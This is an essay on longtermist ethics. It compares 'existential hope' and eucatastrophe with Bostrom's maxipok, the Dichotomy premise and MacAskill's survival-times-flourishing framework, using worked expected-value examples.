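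The examples don't fit the distinction well. The organisation focused on one specific threat might bring about an enormous gain, and the one said to raise hope has existential risk in its name. The examples support Greaves's objection that preparing for danger is simply reducing risk.

Part of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's claim still holds, because some kinds of preparation help with opportunities as well as dangers. A store of seeds is useful only after a disaster, but an international body that can weigh evidence and reach a decision quickly would help both in a pandemic and in deciding whether to answer the alien craft.

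Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of going extinct and, if it survives, a 10% chance of seizing an opportunity that makes the future worth 500 instead of 100. The expected value is 0.8 × (0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 100) = 112. Preparation that halves the risk of extinction raises this to 126. Preparation that doubles the chance of seizing the opportunity raises it to 144. If one institution does both, the expected value is 162. This is slightly more than the 158 reached by adding the two separate gains, because a lower risk of extinction also makes humanity more likely to survive to seize the opportunity.

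Reducing risk can also be a eucatastrophe if the world is dangerous enough. If the chance of eventual catastrophe is 80% and an unexpected agreement cuts it to 20%, the expected value of a future worth 100 rises from 20 to 80, well past Greaves's threshold of doubling. If the chance falls from 10% to 5%, expected value rises only from 90 to 95. So people who believe the world is in great danger have the most reason to call general safety work a source of existential hope, although the label doesn't change the work.

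Cotton-Barratt's remark about aiming for "a positive intermediate state" doesn't depend on the link between preparation and hope. Someone who asks what condition the world should be in by 2050 might choose to improve how governments cooperate, a goal they wouldn't have reached by considering any single risk. William MacAskill's later idea of "viatopia" develops this thought. In the thread, Cotton-Barratt asked readers which other states they could aim for, and got few answers.

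### How the Foresight Institute widened the term

The Foresight Institute has tried to supply such answers. Its president, Allison Duettmann, started the website Existentialhope.com and made the case for it in the Quartz article *"Existential Hope" is the website the world needs*. She wrote that the best way to bring about a good long-term future might be to focus on the possibilities that make people want it, rather than on the risks that could prevent it.

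The institute uses "eucatastrophe" for any event after which the expected value of the world would be much higher, but gives no threshold. *Existential Hope and Existential Risk* (Skoglund and elteerkers, 2023) reports that the institute's examples have included safe fusion energy and cryopreservation, the storage of bodies or tissue at very low temperatures. Elteerkers runs the institute's Existential Hope programme and is Skoglund's partner, and both disclose that this could bias them. They say the programme uses the term much more broadly than Cotton-Barratt and Ord seem to have intended.

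The programme's list includes inventions that may not be eucatastrophes, such as fusion. As with full automation, people may eventually develop fusion anyway, so getting it early would be a eucatastrophe only if the timing mattered permanently, for example because cheap energy prevented a war from which civilisation would not have recovered. An invention can be put on the list without an argument of this kind.

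Much of the early work on existential hope consisted of imagining good futures. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) describes a workshop in San Francisco where Ord and Hanson spoke and participants wrote scenarios. One scenario has spaceships with fish ponds and zero-gravity sports, and another, "Flying Cows", has electric bicycles flying over the countryside. In "Good Singularity", technology advances at the best possible rate and always in line with human values, and one sign of progress after ten years is a higher approval rating for Congress. Most of the scenarios assume that people have already solved the hardest problem, keeping powerful technology in line with human values.

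A later project, AI Pathways, is more specific. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers interviewed experts and wrote two scenarios with timelines and trade-offs. In one, people get most of the benefits of advanced AI from powerful tools that have little ability to act on their own. In the other, progress is decentralised and favours defensive technologies. Foresight Institute had forecasting questions written about milestones in each scenario and offered $5,000 for the best comments on them. This comes closer to the 2015 concept than the workshop did, because forecasters can estimate the probability of a milestone and people can then ask what would raise it.

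The programme has since turned more towards the public. In September 2025 it announced a $10,000 prize for memes. *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* (Elte, 2025) explained that most of our shared reference points for the future, such as *1984* and *Black Mirror*, are dystopian, and that good futures have nothing as memorable. The programme also launched a free course on imagining hopeful futures with AI, which Elte said was meant to get a wider range of people thinking about where AI is going, especially those without technical training. In spring 2026 Existential Hope published an analysis of more than 100 conversations and essays about positive futures and ran a $10,000 contest for maps of AI futures worth building. Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* page lists a podcast, with guests such as the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and seven fellowships a year for early-career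 scientists and entrepreneurs. The grant that the Future of Life Institute announced in July 2026 is for "compelling, actionable visions" to guide technology, with more participation from around the world.

The wider use of "existential hope" brings in people who would never read a paper about expected value and gives them something concrete to argue about, but the term no longer helps anyone compare projects. Existential Hope's *What if the future could actually be good?* defines existential hope as a belief that people can build a flourishing future. A newsletter can strengthen that belief in every reader without changing the probability of a good future. It raises existential hope in the 2015 sense only if readers do something useful that they would not otherwise have done.

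### Positive aims as a guide

Skoglund and elteerkers collect practical arguments for paying more attention to very positive futures, along with the objections. Their first argument is that thinking about such futures helps people choose between projects. Preventing extinction is worth more the better the future is likely to be, so anyone who compares it with helping people today needs some idea of how good the future could be. Thinking about very positive futures can also break ties. If work on AI safety and work on nuclear security reduced existential risk equally, they would favour AI safety, because safe AI could also do enormous good. For the same reason, they would favour neglected green technology over campaigns to persuade people to burn less fuel.

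The tie-breaker is sound but rarely settles the choice, since two projects will hardly ever reduce risk by exactly the same amount. If one reduces it by much more, the comparison depends on how large and how likely the other's extra gain is, which nobody knows. Skoglund and elteerkers see this as a reason for more research. They believe few people have tried, so people could learn a lot from early work.

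This research can wait only if no decision made in the meantime closes off the best futures. The case for waiting is that, if humanity survives the next century, people will have plenty of time to work out what they want and will probably be better at it than we are. Skoglund himself thinks that most people who want to shape the long-term future should work on existential risk. But Skoglund and elteerkers point out that AI able to automate research could start a feedback loop in which resources and ideas each produce more of the other. The distant future might then arrive within decades, before anyone had decided what to aim for. This is a reason to study a few choices that might soon become permanent, though not to design a whole society now.

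### Technology optimists, and the danger of hurrying

Positive aims could also reach people who dislike talk of risk. Skoglund and elteerkers mention the investor Marc Andreessen and the effective accelerationists, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Such people think that those who worry about existential risk undervalue the benefits of progress. Changing the mind of someone who is building a dangerous technology without much thought for safety would matter a great deal.

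In an essay on the benefits AI could bring, Rudolf and Florence make a similar argument for reviving big ambitions among people who work on AI safety. They say the field began with people who wanted to settle the universe, and that its vision of the benefits has shrunk as the technology has come closer. Some researchers now expect extinction and think only about avoiding it, while people in policy keep quiet about radical benefits so they don't look strange. Rudolf and Florence fear that dwelling on doom could help cause it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he became interested in AI through Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its best-known critics. AI systems also learn from what people write about AI, including predictions that it will turn against us.

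Altman's case can also support the opposite conclusion. If warnings about AI's potential power attracted someone to building it, excited descriptions of its benefits might attract even more people. Skoglund and elteerkers accept that their approach could encourage unchecked development. To guard against this, they propose promoting differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones.

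That requires people to tell the two apart. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought in 1955 that nobody could have the benefits of technology without the dangers, because "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen gives the example of brain-computer interfaces, which some people hope will help humans keep up with AI that has escaped control, but which could also create new opportunities for misuse. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do terrible damage if it obeyed a doomsday cult. Nielsen fears that science will one day produce "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways for a small group to cause a catastrophe, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner.

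He is a scientist who considered changing careers over these fears, so his caution is not hostility to progress. His argument counts against treating inventions as gains by default, which the looser use of "eucatastrophe" encourages. It doesn't count against every attempt to seek gains, since a shift in values or a better way of settling disputes doesn't give anyone a new weapon.

### The record of utopias

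People who have tried to build paradise have often done great harm. Skoglund and elteerkers quote the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who says that utopian thinking produces, at best, badly planned cities and failed communes. At worst, he says, people who believe their movement is finally building paradise become willing to purge and crush anyone in the way.

Expected value reasoning can feed this kind of fervour. If one possible future is worth a million times more than the others, a tiny increase in its probability seems to outweigh almost any harm done now. But preventing extinction involves equally large numbers, and a government could use them just as easily to justify mass surveillance. Pursuing a utopia has a danger of its own because people disagree about what a perfect society would be, whereas nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. Anyone who builds one utopia has to overrule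 the people who want another.

That makes the objection strongest against detailed blueprints. Holden Karnofsky finds that utopias put readers off because they tend to sound dull, with nothing left to struggle against, and homogeneous, since a description of daily life makes it sound as if everyone has to live that way. Some writers have therefore proposed aims without a fixed destination. The technology writer Kevin Kelly's "protopia" is a world that keeps getting a little better. Eric Drexler and Mark Miller's "Paretotopia" moves towards changes that benefit some people and harm no one. These aims give a fanatic much less to impose, but they also provide less guidance, which was the first thing positive aims were supposed to offer. A researcher can't use "a little better each year" to choose between two projects.

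### Do hopeful messages make people act?

The remaining argument is about motivation. Skoglund and elteerkers note that many early thinkers about existential risk, including Bostrom and Sandberg, were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. They suggest that these thinkers worried about losing the future because they had seen how good it could be. Sandberg has said that "you have to be optimistic about the future to want to save it". A commenter on their post cited Martin Luther King's dream as an example of a hopeful vision rather than a frightening one.

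A few unusual thinkers and a famous speech can't show what would motivate most people. Skoglund and elteerkers give reasons to expect that preventing existential catastrophe would motivate more people than hopeful visions would: existential risks threaten people who are alive now, survival is a simpler goal to rally behind, and cheerful visions can seem naive or make the problem feel less urgent.

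Experiments could help settle this, but there are few on AI or the long-term future, and the best evidence comes from research on climate change. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) combined 46 quantitative results on hope and climate engagement, such as support for policies. When researchers tried to make people more hopeful, engagement rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person from the hopeful group is more engaged than a random person from the comparison group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if hope made no difference.

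People who already felt hopeful were somewhat more engaged (a correlation of 0.18), but what they hoped for mattered much more. Engagement had a correlation of 0.40 with hope about being able to act themselves, and −0.40 with hope that climate change wasn't really a problem. These correlations don't establish causation, since taking action may itself make people hopeful. Still, they suggest that a campaign for existential hope should tell people what they can do, and that a general message that the future will be wonderful might even make them less likely to help.

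Vivid stories about the future may not be enough either. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a randomised test in which people read AI-written letters about the climate in the voice of someone from the future. The letters stirred emotions but didn't make people do more, and a letter from the reader's own future child worked no better than one from a stranger. There were also signs that putting good and bad outcomes in the same message makes the good one seem less achievable. If that holds elsewhere, it is a problem for Skoglund and elteerkers, who want people to hear about great risks and great benefits together.

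The studies on AI have tested warnings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard of people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation about existential risk from AI. The sample was roughly 90, judging by the reported correlations. The median estimate of the risk, if development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and afterwards 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. But the audience had chosen to attend, and the survey measured their opinions that day, not what they did later.

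Experts seem harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading short pieces about AI safety, but the change was too small to rule out chance. They liked an extract by Stuart Russell best. Neither study compared a hopeful message about AI with a frightening one, or followed participants to see whether they changed what they worked on.

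## The case that preventing catastrophe already covers the upside

A person can want wonderful futures as much as anyone in the Existential Hope programme and still think that the way to reach them is to prevent catastrophes. Bostrom made the best-known case for this in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with how much value the future could hold.

### The cost of delay

Stars are now heating empty space with energy that a spacefaring civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives. Bostrom estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies around our own, which he took to contain about ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. At roughly one lifetime per century, more than ten trillion lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed. If minds can run on computers, and if,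 as he assumed, a star could power 10⁴² operations per second and a human brain needs about 10¹⁷, the loss rises to about 10²⁹ lives per second.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk should take priority over settling space sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, and our actions are unlikely to change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. A small change in the probability that settlement happens at all therefore matters far more than a change in when it happens. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

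Suppose that settled space produces value at a steady rate for a billion years. A delay of ten million years loses 1% of that value, so if settlement is otherwise certain, the delay is as bad as a drop of one percentage point in the probability of settlement. If settlement has only a 50% chance, a delay loses value only half the time, so a percentage point is worth about 20 million years. By the same arithmetic, bringing settlement forward by ten years is worth about as much as raising its probability by one in a hundred million. Bostrom concluded that for standard utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

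He thought that many other views reach the same conclusion, as long as they don't give less weight to a person's welfare because many others are happy or because the person lives later. The conclusion doesn't follow for people who care only about those who are alive now or will exist anyway. For them, extinction in 2003 would have cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a disaster on roughly the same scale as world poverty. They would also have a reason to want faster technological progress, because people alive today can benefit from settling space only if the technology arrives before they die.

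### Maxipok

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok in his 2002 paper on existential risks and restated it in 2013. Under this rule, anyone acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule goes beyond defence because Bostrom's idea of catastrophe is broad. In the 2013 paper, he counted permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never becomes technologically mature, as an existential catastrophe.

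In the earlier example, the future is worth 100 if S happens and 10 if it doesn't, and S has a 2% chance. A future without S is therefore worth 90% less than the best humanity could reach. By that standard, permanently missing S is a catastrophe, so people following maxipok should try to raise the 2%. Someone looking for eucatastrophes would do the same, so the concept of eucatastrophe adds nothing to the list of things worth doing.

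This argument works only if loss is measured against the best possible outcome. On the definition Cotton-Barratt and Ord chose, which Greaves also prefers, missing S lowers expected value from 11.8 to 10. That 15% loss isn't a catastrophe, so maxipok would give no reason to pursue S. Anyone who thinks that preventing catastrophe covers the upside must therefore accept that humanity in this example has a 98% chance of an existential catastrophe, even if everyone goes on living pleasantly and nothing seems to go wrong.

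Medium-sized gains are harder for this argument to cover. Suppose people could permanently raise the value of the future from 100 to 130. Missing this chance would lose only 23% of the best reachable future, which is hardly a drastic loss, so maxipok gives no reason to pursue the gain. The philosopher Nick Beckstead made a general version of this objection in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). He accepted that humanity's long-term potential matters enormously, but pointed out that many kinds of action might affect it and that Bostrom's argument gives no reason to prefer reducing existential risk to the others.

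Bostrom replied that the concept of existential risk is most useful to the extent that likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful if many futures in between are about equally plausible.

### The premise behind the rule

The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi examine this premise, which they call Dichotomy, in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Dichotomy is the claim that the difference humanity makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some very high value, and that we cannot move the future outside these two clusters.

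Suppose every future is worth either 0 or between 99 and 100, and the good ones have an 80% chance. Raising every good future to 100 would add at most 0.8 to expected value, while removing the 20% risk of a future worth 0 would add about 20. With numbers like these, any project that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best at preventing catastrophe. This is MacAskill and Assadi's precise version of maxipok, which they apply only to the decisions that matter most for the long-term future.

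If Dichotomy is false, following maxipok can do harm. In one thought experiment, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would reduce this to zero, but it would also permanently restrict freedom and diversity, making the future 5% worse at every later time. If the future is otherwise worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet following maxipok would still mean choosing the government because it removes the risk of extinction.

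A believer in Dichotomy has to say that this case is unrealistic because either the government would eventually relax its restrictions and the future would recover, or the restrictions would ruin nearly everything. But it is hard to see why an intermediate outcome couldn't last, so Dichotomy needs further support.

### Would surviving societies converge on the best course?

Bostrom suggested that "sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while others escape. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would go on to achieve about 90%.

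One objection is that a single immortal dictator could rule the world. Without pressure from rivals, the future would depend on what the dictator happened to want. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it if that knowledge would change what they wanted.

A more promising argument for convergence is that if future people are immensely rich, even slightly altruistic ones might devote almost all their wealth to doing good. Most people want things for themselves and also have at least a weak wish to do good, and the first kind of desire is easier to satisfy. Suppose someone's utility is ln(x) + y/1,000,000, where x is the dollars they spend on themselves and y the dollars they spend on doing good. Another dollar spent on themselves adds about 1/x, which is more than the 1/1,000,000 a charitable dollar adds until x reaches a million. So they spend their first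 million dollars on themselves and give away the rest, which is 99.9% of their money if they have a billion.

But not all selfish desires level off. Some people may want to live ever longer, or to collect as many galaxies as they can. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive is satisfied once they are, but if many people want this, they can compete without limit. Others may spend their fortunes building endless temples to a god who doesn't exist.

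Giving by today's billionaires isn't very encouraging either. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. This is weak evidence about people who might be millions of times richer, but it shows that becoming very rich doesn't reliably make people generous.

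Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask whether most people would aim at the good even in favourable conditions. They use "aim at the good" to mean wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who would still want to reduce poverty after learning that something else was better doesn't aim at the good in this sense.

People with very different values already agree about a lot, which is one reason for optimism. But health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any goal, so agreement about them may not last once everyone has plenty. People who care about pleasure might turn themselves into beings in undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which might look like a disaster to people who think a good life consists in getting what you want. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot will still be near each other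 after ten metres, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

Past moral progress is also an uncertain guide to the future. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to industrialise first, or because they suit economies that depend on human labour, which advanced AI could replace. Many victims of injustice also won their rights by campaigning for them, but chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

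Superintelligent advisers could correct the factual mistakes and bad reasoning that cause much of today's moral disagreement, but people would still choose what to ask and whether to listen. For example, even if you suspected that a million years of reflection would lead you to stop giving your partner's interests special weight, you would probably buy them a birthday present anyway.

Moorhouse and MacAskill rely most on a dilemma about what morality is. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, the truth could be so alien that people who learned it wouldn't want to act on it. If there are no such facts, people who start with different values have no independent truth to lead them to agree. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that no one has yet had. Moorhouse and MacAskill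 doubt that shared human preferences are specific enough to settle that question.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that summarises MacAskill and Assadi's paper, argues that people who aim at the good should converge in their moral views. Such people are uncertain about ethics, and theorems about rational agreement suggest that their probabilities for different moral theories should come together if they pool what they know. But those theorems assume that everyone has the same prior probabilities, which is a large part of what is in dispute. Nor would convergence guarantee that the shared view was true.

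### Trade as a substitute for agreement

People who aim at the good might not need to convince everyone else if they can trade. A millionaire who badly wants Roman coins with Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them while owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because other people care less about the coins. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a group that wanted a pleasant world of ordinary human life could similarly take the Milky Way while a group of total utilitarians took every other galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. A minority that cared about digital minds could likewise pay the majority to treat them well, if that didn't cost much.

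Trade is much less useful between groups that always want more resources and want to use them differently. Suppose two such groups each control half of the galaxies, and each thinks the other's projects are worthless. Without a deal, each gets 50% of the value it would get from controlling them all. If they can find a shared project that each considers 90% as good as its own, perhaps a society of beings who are both blissful and wise, each gets 90%. But if each group's ideal is very particular, there may be no such project, and each still gets 50%. Similar groups can have the most trouble trading. For example, two sects that care only about worship, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

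Many people who always want more may also be selfish. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, about ten in a thousand will have desires that keep growing with their resources. People with the correct moral view would then start with at most a small share of the disputed resources.

Threats could make things worse than having no trade. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her what she wants. Bob is then worse off whether or not he gives in. If suffering counts for more than happiness, or is easier to produce, a few threats carried out on a cosmic scale could cancel most of the good in the future.

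Moorhouse and MacAskill still regard trade as the most likely way to reach a near-best future if the best futures are hard to reach by chance. MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, assuming survival, from under 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade. That estimate doesn't refute Dichotomy on its own, since a 5–10% chance of a near-best future, with almost no value otherwise, would give the same figure.

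The benefits of trade depend on how widely people share power, whether majorities can ban what minorities value, and whether anyone can stop extortion. This counts against Dichotomy, because all of these come in degrees and people can change them without preventing anything that looks like a catastrophe.

### Is a near-best future easy to reach?

Dichotomy could also be true if there is a limit to how good the future can be and most surviving societies will get close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world of a hundred billion happy people who are free, at peace and surrounded by restored nature. Hardly anyone would trade this world for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that such a world already has a good part of the value that any future could have.

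Mathematically, this can be expressed by adding up everyone's wellbeing and passing the total through a function that rises towards a ceiling, such as the hyperbolic tangent. In suitable units, a total of 1 gives 76% of the maximum value, 2 gives 96% and 3 gives 99.5%. Multiplying a total of 3 by a trillion adds less than half a percentage point. If humanity's future is likely to have a total well above 3 unless some disaster brings it close to 0, nearly all the possible outcomes have either close to the maximum value or close to none.

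But this works only if the ceiling on value is neither too high nor too low. If it is too high, surviving societies will reach very different fractions of it. If it is so low that the world has nearly reached it, the future can add little, and the argument for giving existential risk such priority fails.

This kind of function also counts the wellbeing of everyone who has ever lived, including ancient peoples and any aliens. How much good we can do would then depend on how well the Sumerians lived, which seems absurd. And if the universe already contains a huge amount of wellbeing, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range the curve is nearly straight, so creating ten times as much wellbeing is again worth about ten times as much. Good futures are then no longer close together in value, despite the ceiling. If there is no matching lower limit, bad futures could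 also differ enormously in value.

### Is the best use of resources vastly better than the rest?

One defence remains for those who accept that value has no low ceiling and that societies may not converge. They can argue that one use of resources is so much better than the others that everything else is close to worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call this best use "valorium". If only pleasure matters, for instance, valorium might be whatever computing material produces the most pleasure per unit of energy, and a civilisation that didn't make it would achieve almost nothing.

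They take the claim to mean that the best uses are, on average, more than a thousand times as good as other positive uses that people are likely to choose. The restriction to likely choices matters because an outcome can be rare among possible arrangements of matter without being unlikely. Almost all possible arrangements are worthless, but very few are working cars either, and General Motors still makes cars.

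Some people report experiences far better than the rest of their lives. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic episodes were worth ten years of life, or perhaps all of it. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

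Research on perception gives some reason to expect smaller differences. The felt strength of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings work similarly. But this may hold only within one kind of experience. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding one baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

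MacAskill and Assadi also suggest imagining a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible and otherwise ten years of neutral experience. Most people would probably take the guarantee, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had. But they may be unable to imagine how good an experience could be. There was little evolutionary pressure for humans to feel extreme joy, because a few minutes of success couldn't help our ancestors reproduce as much as a few minutes of danger could harm their chances. Other kinds of mind might be capable of much greater joy.

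MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the claim if pleasure is what matters, and find it even harder to judge on other theories of what matters. For example, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

### When groups divide the future

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space. If one group makes valorium with 30% of the resources and the others make things of little value, the future is worth about 30% of the best one. Raising that group's share to 31% would improve the future a little without averting any catastrophe. A single person can also split a budget between the good and other things. MacAskill and Assadi think the possibility of such splits undermines Dichotomy whichever defence someone prefers. A low ceiling on value might avoid the problem, since a small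 share of resources could be enough to reach it, but not if other groups use their shares to create suffering.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argues that dividing territory among enough groups might support maxipok. Across a vast number of territories, good and bad choices would tend to average out, so most futures in which humanity survives would have about the same total value. Surviving until the division would then matter most.

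This argument assumes that the territories turn out well or badly independently of one another. If a few governments carry out most of the settlement, or settlers everywhere depend on AI systems with similar values, one early decision could affect thousands of territories in the same direction, which would make the average much easier to change. Even if the futures did cluster, they might cluster around something mediocre, in which case MacAskill's question of how to improve them would still be worth asking.

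### Can uncertainty rescue Dichotomy?

Nobody can be confident about convergence, ceilings or valorium. MacAskill and Assadi first conclude that this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy. Someone who thinks that futures may fall into two clusters or be spread out evenly will, on combining those possibilities, give substantial probability to futures in the middle.

They then point out that this is too hasty. Suppose someone thinks Dichotomy has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, the best futures are worth 1,000 and the rest are worth nothing. If it is false, futures are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Almost all the value at stake is in the case where Dichotomy is true, so this person should act almost as if it were certain.

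This helps only if there is some reason to think that the best futures would be better if Dichotomy were true. For convergence, someone might argue that societies will converge if there are moral facts, and that less is at stake if there aren't. But moral facts could exist without people caring about them. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* adds that many philosophers who deny moral facts would also deny that their view makes anything matter less.

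A ceiling on value helps even less, because it gives no reason to think that the best futures are better. MacAskill and Assadi try several ways of putting different moral theories on a common scale, such as assuming that they all agree about how bad it is to stub a toe. A ceiling on value doesn't make the best futures come out better under any of these methods.

Valorium is the strongest case. If theories agree about the value of ordinary goods like an unstubbed toe, then more is at stake under a theory on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than ordinary uses than under one on which it is only ten times better, and more still if it is a hundred thousand times better. To stop the hundred-thousand-times theory from dominating, someone would have to think it at least a hundred times less likely than the thousand-times theory, and apply similar discounts to ever more extreme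 theories. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that anyone knows enough to be so confident. Without that confidence, the expected value of the best use may not be finite, and the argument meant to rescue Dichotomy would let the most extreme theory available determine every decision.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

In comments on the forum post, Cotton-Barratt defends maxipok against some of this criticism. He says a rule of thumb should be judged by how often it gives good advice, compared with other rules people might realistically follow, because it can't be true or false. Bostrom himself called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. Showing that some projects are better than preventing catastrophe doesn't tell anyone how to find them, and Cotton-Barratt thinks MacAskill and Assadi don't really argue that people who looked for such projects would do better.

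He also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suggests that most things that could permanently keep us from the best outcomes would leave the future worth less than 10% of what it could have been, which would make them existential catastrophes themselves. He allows exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. But if the exceptions are rare enough, a person who follows maxipok will seldom choose wrongly.

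This version is more plausible than the strict one, and it is enough for much of Bostrom's case. But it is still a guess about which permanent changes are likely, and Cotton-Barratt presents it as an intuition. It also doesn't make maxipok the best rule. Cotton-Barratt says he has argued against using maxipok as a universal guide, even while roughly accepting Dichotomy, because other rules may work better in practice. Maxipok can also offer little guidance. A reader of Forethought's newsletter version gives the example of people who agree completely that they should reduce the risk from AI but disagree about whether to slow its development or press ahead in the hope of making it safe before someone less careful builds it.

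Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* thinks the rule's great advantage is that people can cooperate on it. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. This is a good reason to favour preventing extinction, but a weaker reason to favour maxipok in the broad sense that makes eucatastrophes unnecessary. In that sense, missing the best future is itself a catastrophe, and governments can't agree to prevent it without some agreement about what the best future would be.

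## The case for improving the futures in which we survive

People who follow maxipok try to make sure humanity avoids catastrophe. William MacAskill thinks they may be neglecting a bigger opportunity, because a future without catastrophe could still be far worse than it might have been. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, he argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves roughly as much priority as making survival more likely.

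### Survival times flourishing

MacAskill splits the expected value of the future into two factors. Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity gets through this century without being locked into a future of roughly zero value. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity does survive, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. He sets that standard at a level the future would reach only about one time in ten thousand. Since futures without survival add almost nothing, expected value is about S × F.

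In his main example, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

In general, the ratio is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), and it varies greatly with S and F. Most of the cases below come from Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell. The last row is an added example for someone who thinks catastrophe is likely.

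| S | F | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting surviving futures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 20% | 50% | 40 points | 10 points | 0.25 |

The ratio is above 1 whenever S is greater than F. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) accepts that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe is very likely. To show that most people don't think so, he cites the prediction site Metaculus's forecast of about 4% for extinction, a figure of 1% from a survey of highly accurate forecasters, and Ord's estimate of 16% for all existential risk this century.

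Part of the ratio arises because MacAskill defines failure to survive narrowly. In the supplement with Trammell, a future is worth "near zero" only if it is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, so a permanent dictatorship worth 2% of the best feasible future counts as survival. If the expected value of the future had been 10% of that best future, the dictatorship would destroy four-fifths of it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would presumably call that an existential catastrophe and count preventing it as work on existential risk, whereas MacAskill would count it as work on flourishing.

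### Why the size of a problem is not enough

The ratio of 36 compares two complete solutions, and nobody can completely solve either problem. Someone choosing a project needs to know how much they can change S or F. With S at 80% and F at 10%, adding a percentage point to F is worth eight times as much as adding one to S. But if the same effort could raise S by one point or F by a tenth of a point, working on survival would be slightly better.

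In Forethought's supplement, MacAskill and Trammell therefore also consider how neglected each problem is and how much progress extra work would bring. They guess that poor flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving, and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable. They say that the differences in neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel. Taken literally, the figures make work on flourishing between 10 and 1,000 times as valuable as work on survival. They conclude only that it is "at least in the same ballpark", which is sensible given how little they know about tractability.

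They also point out that a world that needs saving is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10% and the risk is 20%, as before. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, they are 95% likely to be in the badly run world, so the future they save has an average F of only 1.9%. This makes preventing catastrophe about a fifth as valuable as it first seemed.

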